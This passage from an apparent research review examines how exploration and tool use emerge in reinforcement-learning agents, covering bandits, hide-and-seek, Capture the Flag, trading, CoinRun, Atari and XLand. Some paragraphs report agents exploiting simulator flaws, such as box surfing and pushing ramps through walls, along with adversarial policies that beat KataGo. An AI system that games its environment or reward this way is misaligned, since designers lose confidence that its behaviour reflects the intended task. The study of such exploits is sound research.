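On the first pull, the informative arm yields 0.55 points on average and any other arm yields 1.4, so an agent maximizing only its next reward would avoid the informative arm. Over five pulls, however, an agent that pulls the informative arm once and then the winning arm collects 20.55 points on average, compared with 11 for an agent that tries the other arms in turn until it finds the winner. The trained agent pulled the informative arm first and the winning arm from then on.

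This is the lesson of the tiger problem. The network learned it from reward alone, and we can see that directly in its choice of arm. Two details limit what we can conclude. The informative arm was always in the same position, so the agent did not have to work out where to look for information. Training also included an entropy bonus, a small reward for varied choices, which Wang and colleagues gradually reduced to zero. A beginner only loses points by pulling the informative arm, as it does by listening for the tiger, so the bonus may have kept the agent trying that arm long enough to learn its use. But the bonus can't explain why the trained agent chose that arm every time, because it rewards varied choices.

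The strategies were also tailored to the problems the agents trained on. In a simpler version, Wang and colleagues used two arms whose chances of reward always added up to one, so if one arm was bad, the other was good. Agents trained on these pairs did about as well as a near-optimal hand-designed method. But when the two arms' chances were unrelated, they did worse than agents trained on unrelated arms.

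### Removing the conditions one at a time

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tried to establish when agents explore without a separate incentive to do so. They proposed three conditions: tasks recur, so that old information stays useful; the agent remembers earlier episodes; and training credits actions for rewards in later episodes.

They tested this on a three-armed bandit and on Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. Reaching the goal after $t$ steps gave a reward of $1/t$. After each episode, the task changed with probability $1/n$, so the agent faced each bandit or grid for $n$ episodes on average.

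Rentschler and Roberts used Q-learning to retrain Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, as the agent. In this method, the network estimates the future reward from each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The method normally adds some random actions, but the trained agent took none here. The agent read its history of actions, observations and rewards as tokens, and the researchers varied its memory by changing how many tokens it could see.

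They scored the agent on a scale where random play gets 0 and an oracle that knows the best strategy gets 1.

| Condition | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks last 30 episodes on average, memory of 1,024 tokens, credit for later episodes | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Tasks last 3 episodes on average | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| New task every episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Shortest memory tested (32 tokens in the bandit, 64 in Frozen Lake) | −0.052 | −0.001 |
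| No credit for later episodes | little change | 0.408 |

In the bandit, the full set-up beat Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.614. Memory length mattered more in Frozen Lake, where each episode takes up more tokens. With a memory of 256 tokens, the agent scored 0.792 in the bandit, slightly better than with the longest memory, but only 0.120 in Frozen Lake.

The last row surprised Rentschler and Roberts. Without credit for later episodes, the bandit agent learns to predict only the reward from its next pull, so it should keep pulling the arm with the best record. They suggest that it accidentally imitates Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a range of plausible values for each arm, draws one value from each range and pulls the arm with the highest draw. A rarely tried arm has a wide range, so it sometimes has the highest draw. If Llama's estimates vary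 haphazardly with the details of its history, the variation could have a similar effect.

As evidence, Rentschler and Roberts ran the agent many times on the same bandit, starting each run with a different random history. Its choices differed widely between runs at first and converged as it gained experience. But an agent that always pulled the arm with the best record could produce the same pattern, if the histories came from that bandit and different arms happened to do well in each. Rentschler and Roberts do not say whether the histories came from the same bandit, so the explanation remains a conjecture. They think accidental variation works less well in Frozen Lake because more distant rewards are harder to estimate. That would fit the fall from 0.670 to 0.408, although 0.408 is still far above random play.

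### How much the scores reveal about exploration

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration collapses without recurring tasks or memory. They infer this mainly from reward, which is a poor measure of exploration here. If the bandit changes after every pull, no strategy can beat chance, because earlier pulls give no information about the next set of arms. The score had to fall to about 0 whatever the agent had learned. Even Thompson sampling, which explores by design, fell to −0.066. Similarly, with the shortest memory, an agent that explored but forgot the results would score badly.

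High scores are ambiguous too. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* argues that an agent's returns are not a fair measure of exploration, and the bandit results of Duan and colleagues illustrate why. With five arms and a hundred pulls, random play earned 49.9 points and their trained agent earned 78.7. A greedy rule, which always pulls the arm with the best record so far and never tries one just to learn about it, earned 74.8. Its gain over random play was about 86% of the trained agent's gain.

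Rentschler and Roberts also recorded where their agent went in one Frozen Lake grid over ten runs. In the first three episodes, it spent 85% of its steps on the starting square and the square below. The share of steps it spent in holes fell from 9% in those episodes to 0.2% from the eighth episode on. These results are good evidence that the agent learned from its mistakes, but weaker evidence that it searched systematically. In some runs it never found the goal, and its worst failures came from repeatedly walking into walls.

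Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) measured exploration more directly in *METTA*. They gave agents several episodes in a maze that offered reward only at the goal, and recorded how much of the open area each agent visited. After 1.5 million steps of training, their own agent, which has a new kind of memory, covered 45%. Two earlier designs covered 25% and 33%, and the latter visited exactly the same places in every episode. All three were built to adapt over several episodes, so recurring tasks and some form of memory are evidently not enough for good exploration.

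Rentschler and Roberts trained the Frozen Lake and bandit agents entirely on records of random actions, so the agents never had to find their first rewards for themselves. Before each test, the researchers filled the agent's memory with more random play. If that play came from the task about to be tested, some of the exploring was already done when the test began. "Exploitation only" accurately describes the objective, but the variety in the data came from random play.

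Llama had also been pretrained on text, which probably gave it some of its ability to use a long history. If so, the later training partly elicited an existing skill. Pretraining is not necessary for the effect, though, because the networks of Duan and Wang also learned to use what they found without being pretrained.

Finally, Rentschler and Roberts designed their tasks so that exploring increases reward. This is reasonable for testing whether exploration can emerge, and the results fit the theory, which predicts that agents will gather information when doing so increases reward. But the results give little reason to expect exploration in other tasks. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that their conditions may not be sufficient and that the findings may not extend to more complex tasks.

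### Choosing informative experiments

Exploration can also mean deciding which experiment to run. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave an agent a new system of five variables in each episode. Some variables influenced others, and one was hidden. For four steps, the agent could set any visible variable to 5 and see how the others changed. The experimenters then forced one variable to −5, and the agent had to pick the variable that would now have the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked. It received no reward during the first four steps, only a penalty if it used an action meant for the final step.

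The researchers tested the agents on 408 systems whose structures had not appeared in training. Agents that chose their own interventions earned significantly more reward than agents whose interventions were random. They had also learned to interpret the results. When a hidden variable influenced the one the experimenters forced, these agents did better than agents that could only observe.

This is a more general skill than pulling a particular arm, but random choice is easy to beat. There were four visible variables and four steps, and an agent choosing at random tests only 2.7 different variables on average. An agent that tested each variable once, in a fixed order, would have an advantage without adapting its experiments to what it had seen. The task also reserved time for experiments that could not be used for anything else, so the agents learned what to test without ever having to decide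 whether a test was worth making.

### Bonuses that training discovers

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, asked whether training for task reward could produce an exploration bonus. An agent network started from scratch in each "lifetime" of many episodes and learned from rewards that a second network produced. The researchers adjusted the reward network so that agents trained on its output collected more of the real task reward over their lifetimes.

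In a set of rooms with a hidden goal, the reward network learned to favour places the agent had not yet visited. Once the agent found the goal, the network stopped encouraging exploration and rewarded returning there. A standard bonus for rarely visited states kept drawing the agent away even after that. In another task, either of two objects could be the most valuable, while a third was never worth having. The learned reward led agents to try the first two and then return to the better one, avoiding the third throughout.

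The network needed a record of the agent's whole lifetime to do this. When Zheng and colleagues gave it only the current step, performance fell sharply. In the task with three objects, it also did worse when they optimised it for reward within single episodes, since trying an unknown object can lower reward in one episode but raise it in many later ones. These results support the conditions that Rentschler and Roberts proposed, including credit for later episodes. Zheng and colleagues could also read the preference for unvisited places from the learned reward.

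Zheng's experiments also blur the distinction between exploration with and without a bonus. The agents received a reward for exploring, but no designer wrote it, and it existed only because it increased task reward. An agent of the kind Duan and colleagues introduced did better on the same tasks because it could carry a working policy from one lifetime to the next, while Zheng's agents had to relearn how to move around in each one.

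### When success is too rare to learn from

When rewards are rare, meta-reinforcement learning has the same difficulty as training in DoorKey, because an agent can't learn that exploring is useful if exploring almost never leads to reward.

In *MetaCURE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots on tasks such as running at an unknown target speed, rewarding them only when they came close to it. Their system has one policy for exploring and another for using the results. The exploring policy receives a bonus for experiences that help identify the task. The bonus compares two predictors, one given the task's identity and one given only the agent's experience so far, and is large where the first is much more accurate. Pure noise produces no bonus, because the task's identity doesn't help to predict it.

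When Zhang and colleagues removed the bonus, performance fell drastically. This comparison may slightly understate what task reward alone can achieve, because without the bonus their exploring policy learns only from task rewards it collects itself and gets no credit when its discoveries help the other policy. The method of Duan and colleagues does give such credit. It did well at moving a point to a hidden goal but failed on the more complex tasks.

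As a recent alternative, *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* proposes scoring a policy by its best result over several attempts, taking uncertainty about rewards into account. Suppose one action gives 0.5 for certain and another gives either 0 or 0.9, with equal probability. With one attempt, the certain action is better, since the other averages 0.45. With two attempts, trying each action once and counting the better result gives 0.7 on average. The objective includes no bonus for novelty, but failed attempts don't lower the score, so the designer has still made exploration more attractive.

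Other researchers still train exploration deliberately. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trained agents in grid worlds without an external task reward. A second policy searched each grid for states that were hard for the agent to reach, and the system selected goals of intermediate difficulty from these. The agent was not told the goal and had several episodes to discover and reach it. Within 20 episodes, it reached more than twice as many unfamiliar test goals as either random play or an agent pretrained to produce diverse behaviour.

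Even here, the agent's reward comes from reaching the hidden goal, and searching is a means to that end. Pappalardo designed the supply of goals, which kept success from being automatic or out of reach. With this method, the agent still earned no reward on 60% of the tasks in two of the three test sets.

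## Tool use in hide-and-seek and other multi-agent games

In those exploration experiments, the agents met new situations because the experimenters kept generating new mazes and bandits. Agents that learn in the same world can create new situations for one another. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, imagine a solitaire game in which a player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If an opponent places white stones, the game becomes something like Go, and each player faces a new problem whenever the other improves. Leibo and colleagues call such a sequence of problems an autocurriculum. They suggest that some multi-agent systems produce one, and that under certain conditions the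 problems keep getting harder.

### The rules of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by researchers at the AI company OpenAI, provides the classic evidence. In its hide-and-seek game, one to three hiders and one to three seekers share a simulated space with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, nobody earns reward and the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At every later step, each hider gets 1 point if no seeker can see any hider, and loses 1 point otherwise. The seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points if they go too far outside an 18-metre square. They get no reward for touching or moving objects.

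Each agent is a sphere that can move, turn, grab an object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The agents receive the positions and velocities of whatever is in view, the sizes of the boxes and readings from 30 range sensors, but no images.

Baker and colleagues trained the agents with PPO and self-play, in which agents practise against opponents that use the same current policy. The opponents therefore improved as fast as the agents did. All the agents shared one network. When each agent had its own network instead, the same stages appeared, but more slowly.

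### Six stages

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned to spend the preparation time building forts. They pushed boxes together or against walls, locked them and stayed inside. The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. Only 10 million episodes later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building.

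After about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned a further strategy, which the researchers had not expected. They brought a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed onto the box and rode it to the fort. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets agents move themselves even when they are off the ground, and a box they are holding moves with them. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their fort.

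A simple model shows why the skills appeared in this order. Let $f$ be the probability that the hiders shut themselves in a fort, $u$ the probability that the seekers try to get in with a ramp, and $d$ the probability that the hiders have put the ramps out of use. Suppose that a ramp is the only way into a fort and that seekers always find hiders who are in the open. The hiders' average reward per step is then

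$$2f\,[1-u(1-d)]-1$$

and the seekers' is the negative of this. The slope of the seekers' reward with respect to $u$ is $2f(1-d)$, which is zero if nobody builds forts. Forts therefore had to become common before training could favour ramps. The slope of the hiders' reward with respect to $d$ is $2fu$, so locking the ramps pays only once forts and ramp attacks are both common. And as $d$ approaches 1, the seekers gain almost nothing by practising with ramps in the old way and need another way in.

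The reward stayed the same throughout, but the usefulness of each skill depended on what the other team could do. A fort blocks the seekers as the locked door blocks the agent in DoorKey, except that the hiders had to learn to build the fort. All of these skills are instrumental, like fetching the key in DoorKey.

The hiders also learned to work together, often bringing separate boxes to the same building site. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation time than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. A 36% gain is modest for three times as many agents, although the number of boxes also limits how many a team can lock.

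### What the progression depended on

In the test that Baker and colleagues used to measure the effect of scale, agents in the standard set-up needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach ramp defence. This took 34 hours of training. Each update used a batch of 64,000 short pieces of experience. Halving the batch barely changed the number of episodes needed. Baker and colleagues report that runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never converged, but OpenAI's summary of the work says only that these runs did not reach ramp defence in the episodes allotted, so they might have reached it with more.

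Training also relied on a second network that predicted future reward and could see the whole world, including objects hidden from the agents. The agents did not use this network when they played. When this network lacked the full view, agents trained with the same amount of computing never progressed past using ramps.

Fewer stages appeared when the researchers made the world less varied:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Walls | Stages reached |
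|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | none | 2 |

In the last two worlds, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields. Baker and colleagues conclude that randomness helps tool use emerge. The table fits that conclusion mainly for the walls, since fixing the boxes and the team sizes made no difference as long as the walls were random. The researchers also removed the walls instead of fixing them in place, which took away something to build against. In a simpler world where the interior walls were fixed and only the doorways moved, agents still reached four stages. Nobody could lock the ramp in that world, so the hiders pulled it into their room before blocking the doors.

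### Opponents and exploration bonuses

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the same physical world without the game, giving them only a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. The results depended on what counted as a state. When it was just the positions of the boxes, a single agent learned to get around and kept moving boxes. When it was everything that the hide-and-seek agents observe, both the agents and the boxes moved much less. A bonus designed for complicated observations did only slightly better. This is probably because, with so many quantities to vary, an agent can reach a new state without doing anything interesting.

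According to OpenAI, the agents trained on bonuses moved objects with no apparent direction, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. This is good evidence that competition can lead agents to handle objects in useful ways without a specific reward for doing so. It is weaker evidence that competition is the better method in general, because the researchers used a rough measure of skill, how far objects moved, and had chosen a game in which moving boxes was useful.

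### Did the skills transfer?

Baker and colleagues tested whether hide-and-seek had taught the agents anything they could use elsewhere by giving them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and agents pretrained on an exploration bonus. In the counting task, they froze the network and trained only a classifier that read its memory. They continued to train the agents in the other tasks.

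| Task | What the agent has to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Say how many of six boxes went left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than the exploration bonus |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to change rooms | Slightly better than both |
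| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as starting from scratch, reached slightly more slowly |

The last result is the most surprising, because building a shelter around a cylinder closely resembles what the hiders had been doing for hundreds of millions of episodes. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents could clearly move objects precisely in the game but could not use this skill in other contexts after a little further training.

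Baker and colleagues attribute the lack of gains on some tasks to "entangled" skills. In their view, the ability to place a box is mixed up with everything else the network does in hide-and-seek, so further training cannot isolate and reuse it. They conjecture that the gains on other tasks came from reusing ways of representing the world, while the tasks without gains would have required reusing the skills themselves. They did not test this directly, but it fits another of their results. When they repeated the transfer tests with agents from each of the six stages, agents from the running-and-chasing stage, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. Learning to build forts therefore seems to have added little that helped with other building tasks.

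Memory improved during training, and agents from the final stage did 20% better at locking a box and returning than agents from the first. Agents from the first stage also had excellent results on counting, but these disappeared with later training.

The skills were more flexible within the game. When Baker and colleagues tested the trained agents, without further training, in games with four to six hiders or with three or four ramps, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. So the agents had learned more than a fixed routine, but what they learned generalized mostly within hide-and-seek.

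### How much the designers supplied

Grabbing and locking were built into the game. One yes-or-no action attaches an agent to a box, and another makes the box immovable to the other team. The agents did not have to learn to grip or fasten anything, or to recognise a box in an image, so their "tool use" is a much smaller achievement than it would be for a robot with hands and a camera. They did have to learn which objects to use, where to take them and in what order, none of which the reward specified. OpenAI says it did not know the environment supported some of the strategies the agents found.

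The environment also limited what agents could learn, because the autocurriculum could produce new problems only while the boxes, ramps and rules allowed new strategies. Baker and colleagues accept that the environment's range of strategies is "inherently bounded" and that agents would probably not get past the six stages without changes to it.

Tool use also depended on the designers blocking easier strategies. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that the first versions of the playground had no edges. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. They always won this way, so they had no reason to build forts. The designers then put walls around the space and added the penalty for leaving it, but the agents kept finding faults in the simulator. Some hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle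 that sent it through the outer wall and out of the game.

In Baker and colleagues' variations on the game, the outcome depended heavily on effort and reward. In one variation, hiders could also earn points by eating food while hidden, and the food kept reappearing at new places within a central square. When the square's side was a quarter of the width of the play area, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. When it was a fifth, they learned to build a fort around the whole square, and when it was a sixth, they learned this with a third as much training. In another variation, hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around it, but they instead used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and box them in.

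### Tactics in Capture the Flag

Competing agents have learned unrewarded skills in several games, including hide-and-seek. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together to play another of these games, Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to base. The agents trained over 450,000 games, each on a newly generated map, and saw only what a human player would see on the screen.

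Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because one result at the end of a five-minute game provides too little information to judge thousands of actions. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own internal reward, a weighted sum of 13 game events such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. Periodically, the system replaced weak agents with altered copies of strong ones, so the weights evolved towards values that helped agents win. Like agents trained with the reward network of Zheng and colleagues, these agents received direct rewards that no designer had fixed in advance.

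Tagging and picking up flags were therefore rewarded skills. The agents also learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear and to follow a teammate carrying it, though the game gives no points for either. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became common late in training. Changes in the opponents or in the rewards may explain this, since the evolved penalty for letting the other team capture a flag had doubled by then.

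On maps that were new to everyone, two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than two experienced human players. Two professional game testers practised for twelve hours against the same pair of agents and still won only 25% of games. The agents won partly because they aimed better, with 80% of their tags accurate compared with 48% of the humans'. But they still won more often after the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level. They also played well with human teammates they had never met. These results are signs of generality, though they all come from a single game.

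Skills can appear before a team has ever succeeded. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), agents fighting battles in StarCraft were given only a goal state to reach. By two million steps, they had tried several distinct strategies but had never reached the goal. By four million, they had learned techniques that human players use, such as concentrating fire on one enemy. The paper attributes this to exploration that emerges from pursuing a single goal. Unlike an agent in DoorKey, these agents evidently learned something useful from failed attempts.

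### Learning to trade

Competition for the same resources can also lead agents to cooperate. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues built a world where apples and bananas grow on trees (*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Half the agents are apple farmers, who always succeed in picking a ripe apple but have only a 5% chance at each step of picking a banana. They get 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For banana farmers, the numbers are reversed. Agents get no reward for trading, and they lose a quarter of a point for each step they walk.

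The researchers trained 16 separate agents, ten per episode, for an average of 800 million steps each. The agents learned to pick the fruit they were good at picking and trade it for the fruit they preferred. When the researchers doubled the number of apple trees and trained a new population, apples traded for fewer bananas, as elementary economics predicts.

The most interesting skill was profiting from price differences between regions. It appeared on a map that walls divided into an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a neutral one between them. Prices came to differ between the two ends, and when the neutral region had only a quarter of the usual number of trees, about half the agents living there became merchants, buying fruit at one end and selling it at the other. An apple farmer could turn two bananas into nine by buying three apples for each banana at one end and selling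 every two apples for three bananas at the other. It first had to give up two bananas that it could have eaten immediately for 16 points. Merchants earned 22% more than non-merchants among the neutral region's apple farmers and 32% more among its banana farmers.

Here too, other agents created the opportunity, because trading between regions is useless until others have settled on different prices in each region. Scarcity also mattered, since no merchants appeared when there were at least half the usual number of trees.

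As with grabbing and locking, the designers had built in the hardest part, which here was the exchange itself. The agents chose from a menu of 18 offers, such as one apple for two bananas, and the environment swapped the fruit automatically whenever two nearby agents had made compatible offers. Johanson and colleagues also tried versions with less help, including some in which agents had to drop fruit or hand it over, but the agents did not learn to trade sensibly in those. They had learned what to offer and where, but they needed the environment to carry out the exchange.

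Agents can also perform better alongside others without becoming more skilled. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents in a shared world were more likely than lone agents to reach difficult achievements such as placing a furnace. They used crafting tables that others had left behind, which let them skip some steps. They had not learned to do better by watching one another.

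### Hide-and-seek with pretrained players

Seven years after the original study, *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) revisited hide-and-seek with agents built on a pretrained model. One hider prepares the scene, then hands over to one seeker. Each agent sees generated images of the scene and acts by writing short programs. After every round of five games, it reviews what happened and adds notes to a "playbook" for the next round.

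The hiders were building shelters by the fourth round, after at most 20 games, and the seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by the tenth, after at most 50. The original agents needed about 25 million episodes for the first behavior and 100 million for the second. Chi and colleagues warn against treating this as an efficiency comparison, because the pretrained agents already knew about objects, tools and geometry and only had to learn how to apply that knowledge. Their results also come from a single recorded run, and their game differed somewhat from the original.

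Training in the new study thus largely elicited a skill with ramps that the agents already had, while the original agents started from random weights and learned to use ramps from the game. An observer who saw only the finished behaviour could not tell whether it had been elicited or learned from the game.

### Comparable skill without opponents

Robotics experiments can test whether agents need opponents to learn skills like these. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on tasks such as screwing a leg into a table and fitting a drawer into a cabinet. A separate policy learned each task, with no opponent and no human demonstrations. To fit the drawer, the robot learned to flip it over repeatedly, then push it in. To attach the leg, it picked the leg up, pressed it against the table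 to get a better grip, then screwed it in. The reward included no term for flipping or changing grip.

In simulation, the policies succeeded 95% of the time at inserting a peg, 94% with the table leg and 90% with the drawer. On a real robot, versions that worked from camera images succeeded 85%, 56% and 15% of the time, respectively. This object handling is at least as impressive as any in hide-and-seek, where agents could grab a box with a single action.

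Yin and colleagues gave the robot a lot of help. The reward included terms for bringing the gripper near the object and the object near its goal. Episodes also began in many different situations, some with the object already in the robot's grip and others with it almost in place. The robot first learned to finish the task from nearly complete positions and then from earlier and earlier ones. This gave it a sequence of increasingly hard problems, much as opponents do. Scale also mattered. With fewer simulations running in parallel, the robot could learn only the end of the table-leg task.

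Agents can therefore learn elaborate, unrewarded skills without opponents. However, Yin and colleagues' reward specified which object to move and where to put it, so handling that object well was closely tied to the objective. The hide-and-seek reward did not refer to any objects, and boxes and ramps were worth using because of the other team's behaviour.

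## How far learned skills carry over to new tasks

Hide-and-seek training gave agents at most a small advantage on new tasks, even tasks with the same boxes and ramps. The objective may have been too narrow to teach more widely useful skills, or the agents may have had too little variety in training, since they played only one game. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the reward the same and changing how many different situations the agent trains in.

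### More levels of the same game

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, gets past monsters and other obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the right end. A program can generate as many levels as experimenters need. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels.

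Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels repeated them more often. Agents with fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on familiar levels than on new ones, a failure known as overfitting. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels. Agents with an unlimited supply of levels, which encountered about two million, did best on new ones. The reward and the amount of training were the same for every agent, so the difference must come from the variety of levels.

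Variety can also improve performance on the training levels themselves. In a harder version of the game, with several coins scattered over platforms, agents trained on more levels eventually did better on those levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that easy levels prepared the agents for hard ones, and that having more levels pushed them towards skills that worked across levels.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the test to a collection of procedurally generated games and found that agents trained on 500 levels overfit heavily in most of them. In some of the others, the gap between performance on training levels and on new levels was small only because the agents played badly on both.

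### Easier versions of Atari games

Researchers usually test Atari agents on the same game they trained on, where the best agents score far above people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) instead tested agents on altered games, most of which were easier than the originals. They altered each game by overwriting values in its working memory. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player. In Pong, they froze the opponent's paddle while the ball travelled towards the agent.

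The agents had trained for 200 million frames, or more than five weeks of continuous play at normal speed. The researchers tested them on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every type of agent did significantly worse overall on the variations than on the originals. In a closer comparison of 15 games, agents trained with the IMPALA algorithm lost more than half their performance on 10, and the other standard agents lost even more. Human volunteers who had played the originals for less than half an hour improved on 13 of the 15.

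In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height. Nothing in training distinguished following the ball from following the paddle. Agents learned to rely on the paddle, and they played worse when it stopped moving, although a frozen opponent makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap between agents and people. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often simplifying a game makes an agent play badly. The volunteers also had 15 minutes with the altered game and could learn as they played, while the agents' networks stayed fixed, and they already knew about balls and roads from everyday life. Still, an agent that had learned to avoid cars in general should have little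 trouble with parked ones, so the failures are good evidence that these agents had learned something narrower than the game seems to require.

Agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels were unaffected by colour changes, but most gameplay changes still hurt their performance. The most robust of these agents, which chose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games.

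### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Atari opponents follow fixed rules, but one might expect an opponent that keeps improving to expose such shortcuts. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. Trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. Yet the adversary plays Go so poorly that it loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by drawing it into a position where a large ring of KataGo's stones can be captured, a danger KataGo overlooks until it is too late. Human experts learned this method and used it without a computer's help to beat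 several superhuman programs. Even when KataGo looked further ahead, examining ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of games.

To fix this, KataGo's developer added such positions to training, and the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained that adversary a little further and raised its success rate from 0 to 92%, using a slight variant of the same trick. They then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, in which the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defender, won 81% of games against it. Replacing the program's network with one of a different design did not help.

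People see these variants as the same trick, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen but not the general danger. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent that judges positions in the same way is unlikely to create the ones that both misjudge. Even an enormous number of games can therefore include few such positions, and the nine rounds show that adding examples doesn't reliably fix the problem. The problem isn't limited to Go. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, found weaknesses in a strong football-playing agent by searching systematically for situations it handled badly.

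### Training on many games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, an environment built by the AI company DeepMind that contains a vast space of games instead of a single one. Each task combines a generated three-dimensional world, a goal for each player and policies for the other players. A program assembles the goals from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a black cube, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The agent receives its goal and a first-person view of the world, and earns 1 point for every step at which the goal holds.

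Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so the system kept adjusting the mix to suit the agent's current ability. The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. The researchers held out 1,678 combinations of world and game for testing, along with 42 hand-designed tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag.

The agent earned some reward in every generated test task that was possible, though a single step of success was enough for that. On a selection of the hand-designed tasks, it earned 39% of the highest conceivable reward without any practice and 77% after half an hour of further training. Agents that spent the same half hour learning from scratch averaged 9% and failed completely on most of the tasks. The agent showed far more transfer than hide-and-seek training produced.

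Some of its behaviour was also inventive. In one test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp to it, a situation the training generator could not produce. It threw objects around until a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. It then fixed the slab in place with a gadget that freezes objects, and walked up. In another test, it had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near both the black and the yellow ones, but the black and yellow ones were apart. It rearranged the cubes for most of a minute and stopped when the arrangement was right, although it could not observe the reward.

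Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have had a general habit of throwing objects around when it saw no solution. If so, the slab landed well by luck, and the agent's skill was in recognising and using the result. Training may also have partly rewarded the habit. In the first two of five training stages, the agent earned reward for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. The researchers added this to encourage exploration, and it directly rewards changing the state of the world. Later stages used only the ordinary reward, but they built on what the earlier ones had taught.

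The agent's skills did not carry over to every new task. When a chasm separated the agent from its target, it fell in and could not get out. No training world had contained an inescapable pit. It also failed when it had to build several ramps and when it had to lure another player onto a certain floor. After half an hour of extra training, it learned an easier version of the luring task.

### Learning the rules of a new world

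DeepMind's next agent, AdA, provides cleaner evidence about trial and error because its training used no exploration reward. The Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules to XLand that change what objects do, as described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they touch. The agent often cannot see some or all of the rules, so it has to find out which objects to combine.

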